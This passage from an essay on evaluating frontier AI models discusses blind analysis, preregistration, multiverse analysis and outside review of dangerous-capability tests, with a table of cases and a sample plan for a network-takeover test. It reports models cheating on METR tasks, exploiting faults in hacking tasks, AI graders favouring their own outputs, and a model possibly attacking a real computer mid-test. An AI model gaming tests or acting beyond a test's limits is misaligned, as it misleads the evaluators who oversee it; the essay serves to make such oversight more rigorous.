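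A secret offset suits an estimate that comes out of a long calculation, such as METR's time horizon, but not a simple success rate, since anyone who can see the runs can count the successes. A computer could secretly choose a number C and whether to display C times the horizon or C divided by it. METR's standard method gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, while using the same slope for every model gave about 8 hours 20 minutes. If C were 30 and the computer had chosen division, the analysts would see 2.5 for the standard method and 3.6 for the shared slope. They would know that the choice of slope changed the result by a factor of about 1.4, but not which option made the model look more capable.

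Experienced analysts could sometimes work out the direction anyway. METR already knows that correcting for noisy task times lowers its estimates, so if the displayed number rose after that correction, its analysts would know that the computer had divided. The evaluator would have to settle such corrections first or apply them before the analysts saw anything.

An outsider should hold the information needed to unblind the results. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes a simple procedure used in an experiment in Japan. A program picks a random offset, encrypts it with a password and hides the true setting from the display. At the end of the measurements, the physicists deposit the encrypted file with someone outside the collaboration. An AI company could deposit its file with a government institute. The Muon g-2 experiment had scientists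 from its own laboratory hold the secret, but that is a weaker precedent for a company, where most employees gain from a successful launch.

### An example with four relabelled models

Suppose a company will add safeguards if its new model succeeds in at least 50 of 100 runs on a set of hacking tasks. The evaluators also have 100 runs on the same tasks from each of three other models. Some runs are hard to judge because the model may have exploited a fault in the task.

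| Model | Clear successes | Disputed runs | Clear failures | Score if half the disputed runs count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 44 | 16 | 40 | 52% |
| Previous model | 34 | 12 | 54 | 40% |
| Older model | 20 | 8 | 72 | 24% |
| Rival's model | 38 | 14 | 48 | 45% |

If the analysts know which runs belong to the new model and want it to stay below the threshold, they only have to find reasons to reject 11 of its 16 disputed runs, which would give it 49%. Each rejection might look reasonable by itself.

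The person who holds the key should label the models A, B, C and D and shuffle the letters separately for each task, so that model A on one task may be model C on the next. If the letters stayed fixed, the analysts could add up each model's scores and guess which was the newest, because the newest model is usually the strongest. With shuffled letters, they can still read and compare runs but can't calculate any model's total. The Brookhaven experiment similarly gave its two frequencies to separate groups with separate secret offsets.

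The analysts now judge all 50 disputed runs without knowing which 16 could decide the verdict. If they accept 25 of the 50, and their decisions don't depend on which model made the run, the new model will on average have eight runs accepted and score 52%. The chance that it has five or fewer accepted, and so stays below the threshold, is about 6%. Before asking for the key, the analysts write down their decisions and the rule for the final score. The outsider then matches the runs to the models and publishes all four scores.

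This procedure stops the analysts from treating the new model differently, but they can still be strict with every model. If they accept only 30% of the disputed runs, the new model will score about 49%. The outsider can detect this strictness if earlier graders have already judged the other models' 34 disputed runs. If those graders accepted 17 and the new analysts accept about ten, the outsider will see that standards have tightened and can ask why.

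### Where hiding the answer is difficult

Graders may recognise a model from its writing even when its name is hidden. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that hiding names barely reduces AI graders' preference for their own work. Human graders may also notice a favourite phrase or coding habit. An evaluator can check for this by asking graders to guess which model produced each transcript. With four models, random guesses would be right 25% of the time on average, and would get 20 or more of 50 right only about 1% of the time. Rewriting transcripts in a neutral style would hide some clues but could also remove details graders need.

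Reading transcripts conflicts more seriously with blind analysis. Klein and Roodman write that none of their methods works if people identify signals by inspecting events one at a time. AI evaluators often have to inspect transcripts that way, because many faults are visible only in what the model did. OpenAI found the harness fault behind GPT-5.6 Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 score by doing this. Evaluators could hide the end of each transcript, so that a reader looking for broken tools can't see whether the model succeeded. This works for a network attack that ends with a clear result, but not for a research plan, because its quality depends on every page.

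If a model does something dangerous during a test, such as attacking a real computer, someone has to stop it at once rather than wait for the unblinding. Medical researchers raised a similar objection about patients in clinical trials, and MacCoun proposed a separate monitoring team that sees everything while the analysts stay blind. An AI company could do the same, as long as the monitors take no part in grading and tell the analysts only that a run ended early. If most of the interrupted runs are the new model's, though, the interruptions will reveal its identity.

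A blind analysis also usually takes longer, according to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses*. Klein and Roodman found that the delay came only from people checking their work more carefully before seeing the answer. The Muon g-2 physicists could spend about three years on their first batch of data, while an AI company may have a few days between finishing a model and releasing it. Before the model was ready, the company would have to build the software for coding names and storing keys, and practise on an older model. Once that software exists, shuffling names for graders takes very little work.

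Klein and Roodman stress that blind analysis solves only one problem, the influence of the experimenter's expectations. It can't make practice networks resemble real companies or define "meaningful uplift" for a developer. Anthropic could not have blinded its survey of Opus 4.6, since the employees had to know the model well to judge it.

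## What the cases share and which remedies have evidence

The table lists nine choices from the AI cases. The third column gives the result under another reasonable choice, then the result under the evaluator's choice.

| Case | Choice used | Change in result | Favoured | Disclosed? | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 biology trial | Correct for many tests | Significant gain → no significant gain | Reassurance | In a footnote | OpenAI |
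| Claude Opus 4's safeguards | Require proof that the danger is absent | Possibly ASL-2 → ASL-3 | Alarm | Yes | Anthropic |
| Novices in the laboratory | Count only people who finish all three core tasks | AI multiplies success by 1.42 → 0.79 | Reassurance | Yes | Hong and colleagues |
| Mythos Preview's network attack | Allow 100 million tokens, not under 30 million | No full completions → 3 in 10 | Alarm | Yes | AISI |
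| GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzle games | Use a harness that discards reasoning | 38.3% → 13.3% | Reassurance | Yes, later by OpenAI | ARC Prize |
| Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon | Use the standard curve and all tasks | 5 hours → 12 hours | Alarm | Yes | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Count cheating as failure | Over 270 hours → 11 hours | Reassurance | Yes | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon | Grade code with automatic tests, not maintainers | 8 minutes → 50 minutes | Alarm | Yes | METR |
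| Claude Opus 4.6 staff survey | Follow up only the worrying answers | 5 of 16 → none | Reassurance | In the system card, not the risk report | Anthropic |

Of the nine choices, five favoured reassurance and four favoured alarm. Developers made three of them, two favouring reassurance, and outside evaluators made the other six, which split evenly. These numbers are too small to show that developers lean towards reassurance.

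Four of the five reassuring results came from practices that are normally sensible: correcting for many tests, requiring complete success, counting cheating as failure and giving every model the same plain harness. The fifth came from the one-sided follow-up to the staff survey. The four practices guard against exaggerated claims of ability, which is useful when a scientist announces a discovery or a company advertises a product, but on a safety test they make it easier to miss a danger.

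Five of the nine choices leave the data unchanged: the statistical correction, the rule behind Opus 4's safeguards, the laboratory trial's main outcome, and METR's analyses of Opus 4.6 and Sol. Anyone with the data could try the alternatives to these. Regrading code requires new graders but no new runs. Changing the token budget or the harness requires new runs, and therefore access to the model.

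A large swing shows that a result is uncertain, but it is evidence of bias only if the choices tend to go one way or someone made them to suit the result. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) separated chance variation from the effect of a choice. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the grading unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, although the winner changed (or became a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out.

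Yorke then asked the grader for a verdict without reasoning, which also meant dropping some other instructions. The score fell by 4.09 points, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. An evaluator who hadn't repeated the original set-up could not have told how much of these changes was due to chance.

Chance variation becomes bias when someone can choose which run to report. Three identical grading runs placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. Handling the same data differently can also change a ranking. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), three models changed rank under another defensible rule for prompts measured more than once.

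### What the published cases leave out

METR accounts for three of the nine rows largely because it publishes its alternative analyses. Companies that publish no tests can't appear in the table, so counting rows would make the most candid organisations look the worst. The table shows how much a reasonable choice can change a result, but not how often this happens or who does it most.

The typical swing is probably smaller than the ones here, because choices that make no difference attract little attention. But the economists and ecologists who hoped for null results seem to have left unwelcome tests out of their papers. If a developer did the same, there would be no case to find, and the hidden cases would then be more reassuring than the published ones.

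### What preregistration changed in medicine

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease from before and after registration became mandatory. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all 55 trials. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later. None of the earlier trials had registered its outcomes before publication, and all of the later ones had.

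Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. Outcome switching is therefore a plausible explanation for many of the earlier successes.

Other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin found that about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so tougher comparisons probably don't explain the fall. They acknowledged that their study could not show that registration caused the fall.

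The study is encouraging about preregistration in general, but less so for AI safety, because registration came with more null results, and a null result is what a developer hopes for in a safety test. Registering one outcome stops a developer from searching for a reassuring one, but that outcome may still be poor at detecting danger, as in the laboratory trial of novices. A developer should register the result that would justify calling the model safe and show that the test could have detected a danger.

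### Registering a plan before the model exists

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for behavioural experiments on AI models. Researchers would record the exact model version, the full prompts, the limits on retries and computing, the primary outcome, and how they will treat refusals and faulty answers. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried, since someone could otherwise test many versions and register only the one that worked.

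To show how much these settings matter, Vaccaro tested whether models' answers drift towards a number they have just seen, as people's do. Across 2,430 combinations of settings, the estimated effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have reported consistent results from three different models and left out the combinations that disagreed.

Horton and colleagues (2023) saw little point in preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it easier to search for a preferred result. Horton and colleagues have a point about public models, because sceptics can rerun the experiment. Outsiders usually can't rerun tests of an unreleased model, so Vaccaro's argument is stronger there. The template is still a proposal, though, and there is no evidence that using it leads to more accurate conclusions.

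In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tested a related remedy for cases where researchers use AI models to classify data and adjust the prompts until they get the answer they want. Researchers register the whole procedure, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. The paper tested this on two tasks with known answers: deciding whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, and judging which of two days' meals had fewer calories.

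When a set of prompts and settings produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first task, 72.7% on the second, and six out of seven in a preregistered follow-up. Some of the false results that didn't repeat may have been due to chance. On the calorie task, a setting counted as producing a false result if at least 53% of about 100 answers went the desired way, which would happen about 31% of the time if a model guessed at random.

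AI developers could adopt this approach easily, because they release new models every few months and can register a plan before the next one is ready. However, because settings often fail to carry over, a harness tuned to the old model may bring out less of the new model's ability. The plan should therefore let evaluators improve the harness after a low score and report both results.

Reporting standards have begun to include preregistration. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has an item on whether developers of an evaluation publicly registered its design before building it. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to register how they will interpret the results.

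### Running many analyses of the same data

A preregistered plan usually commits researchers to one analysis, which may be an unusual one. A multiverse analysis runs all the defensible analyses, and a many-analyst study gives the same data to separate teams. In one such study from 2018, 29 teams tested whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds (0.89 times) to nearly triple the odds (2.93 times) (*ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026).

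These studies require a lot of work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that one in finance involved 343 researchers and took the equivalent of 27 years of one person's time. Gao and Xiao tried a cheaper version, in which 150 AI agents analysed the same stock-market data for $1,558. The agents disagreed for many of the same reasons as people. Those that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%.

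The agents used a narrower range of methods than the human teams. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none used the method that 58% of the human teams had chosen. Gao and Xiao thought the agents' instructions might partly explain this. A set of AI analyses can therefore make a result look more robust than a set of human analyses would.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether analysts' beliefs affect their results. In an earlier study of immigration and support for the welfare state, the results of 42 human teams had tended to match their political views. Miao and colleagues gave AI agents opposing beliefs and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the corresponding gap among the human teams. A smaller gap remained after they scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

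For *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets, including one from METR's trial of whether AI tools slow down programmers. Suggesting a belief alone, by calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible, made only a modest difference to the results. Telling agents to look for supporting evidence had a larger effect. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones, with the largest difference on METR's data.

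The amount of searching may explain why findings about beliefs differ. Miao and colleagues' agents each had to try 100 analyses over ten rounds before choosing one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they continued. A developer that hopes its model is safe may be in a similar position, since each further analysis is another chance to find a reassuring result.

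Reviewers can't be relied on to notice problems in an analysis. In Miao and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the final reports, and at least two of three human reviewers approved 78% of a sample. The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly, so their approval is not strong evidence that the analyses were sound. Bertran and colleagues used an AI auditor that rejected a third of all runs and more than half of those with confirmation-seeking instructions. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences in results but did not remove them.

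### How unusual is the published result?

Miao and colleagues propose measuring how far a published result lies from the results of other defensible analyses. They call this the m-value:

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

Here t is the published result and T is the result of a defensible analysis drawn at random. An m-value differs from a p-value in that it holds the data fixed and varies the analysis, rather than the reverse. For a safety claim, a one-sided version would be more useful. If 6 of 200 defensible analyses make a model look at least as safe as the published one, the one-sided m-value is 3%, and readers have reason to ask why the developer chose that analysis.

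An analysis can be unusual because it fixes an error that the others share. The m-value also depends on which analyses are compared, so someone could lower or raise it by adding many near-copies of one method.

Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question for about $100 and compared 897 human analyses with them. If the human analyses had been typical, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also be because people use a wider range of methods than AI agents, as Gao and Xiao found, which would put more human results at the extremes.

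A multiverse can also leave out choices that nobody thought to list. Balaji and colleagues point out that about a third of the 1,120 analytical choices recovered in Bertran and colleagues' study did not fit its list of categories. The more serious limit for AI evaluations is that re-analysis can't replace new runs. A multiverse would have shown how much Sol's time horizon depended on how cheating was treated, but not that a different harness could nearly triple its puzzle score.

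### Letting outsiders check

Disclosure is most useful when outsiders can use it to check the results. Marcus used OpenAI's footnote to challenge its biology result, and METR used Anthropic's survey materials to find the miscounted answer. A published assurance that a result is robust is a poor substitute for such details.

Gao and Xiao's second study shows why. They used AI agents to re-analyse ten papers with published data from a management journal. The agents reproduced every paper's main estimate. One agent then listed alternative analyses, and another rejected the invalid ones before anyone saw their results. The share of the remaining analyses that supported a paper's conclusion ranged from 0% to 78%. In five of the ten papers, the authors had explicitly called their result robust, but their own data did not support this.

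Each paper cost between $28 and $96 to check. The checks show that a result can be perfectly reproducible and still depend on a choice the paper never discusses. But the ten papers were not a random sample, and AI agents judged which analyses were valid, so the figures don't show how fragile research is in general.

Similar checks on AI evaluations would need data on every run. A basic file could list a code for the task, the model version, the tokens used, each grader's score, why the run ended and whether anyone suspected cheating. It would give an attacker little help, so a company could publish it even for many biology tests. Outsiders would also need the transcripts to check for cheating or broken tools, and continued access to the same model version to try another harness. For dangerous tasks, a company could limit this access to a government institute or another trusted reviewer.

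The reviewer also needs the right to publish, because a favourable review is less reassuring when the company could have suppressed an unfavourable one. METR did not fully have this right when it reviewed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### When the model doesn't fit the plan

New models often behave in ways that make a fixed plan inadequate. Opus 4.6 saturated Anthropic's research tests, and Sol's cheating made METR's usual rule unreliable. An evaluator who only followed the plan would publish a number they knew was misleading.

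The usual advice is that evaluators should report the planned analysis first, then any deviation and the reason for it. Some recent studies of frontier models already do this. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a plan locked with software that detects any later edit. If the researchers find a flaw after running the experiments, they write a new version of the plan, label the results that depend on the new version, and keep the original on record.

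*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study with a public log of three amendments. One was needed because a model's provider rejected a setting. Another came after the researchers found faults in the procedure, and it led to a partial rerun. The log records which runs had not yet happened when each amendment was made, so readers can see whether a result could have influenced the change.

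Researchers can also plan for some surprises. Vaccaro's template allows rules such as switching to harder backup questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. A safety evaluator could similarly commit in advance to stop using a test to clear models once it is saturated, and name its replacement.

The reply is right about what evaluators should report, but it doesn't settle which result should determine the verdict. A plan therefore needs a default for cases where the evidence is unclear, as it was for Sol.

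### A plan for one hacking test

Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards if it completes a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in at least 20% of attempts. The developer gives this plan to a government institute before the new model is ready.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Primary measure | The share of 60 attempts in which the model takes over the whole network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
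| Exclusions | Replace an attempt only if the software fails before the model takes over the network. If the model succeeds by exploiting a fault in the test, count a success. |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 60 valid attempts. If average progress rises by more than one step in the second half of the token budget, the test can't clear the model. |
| Baseline | Run the previous model 60 times with the same harness. If it averages more than two steps below its earlier result, repair the harness and start again. |
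| Decision rule | 0 to 6 successes: below the threshold. 7 to 11: ambiguous. 12 or more: crossed. |
| Default | Apply the safeguards if the result is ambiguous. The developer may run one more set of 60 attempts, which clears the model only if it has 6 or fewer successes. |
| Deviations | Report the planned result first, then each change and its reason. A change may add safeguards but not remove them. |

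If the model's true success rate is exactly 20%, it has a 3.1% chance of succeeding six or fewer times in the first 60 attempts and being wrongly cleared. Allowing a second set after an ambiguous result raises the total chance of this error to 4.4%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would be cleared on the first set 97% of the time.

Under this plan, models closer to the threshold pass less often. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would pass the first set only 61% of the time, or 84% if the developer uses the second set when allowed. A developer who finds this too strict could decide beforehand to run 120 attempts and allow up to 16 successes. The same model would then pass about 91% of the time without a second set, and a model with a 20% success rate would still be wrongly cleared only about 4% of the time.
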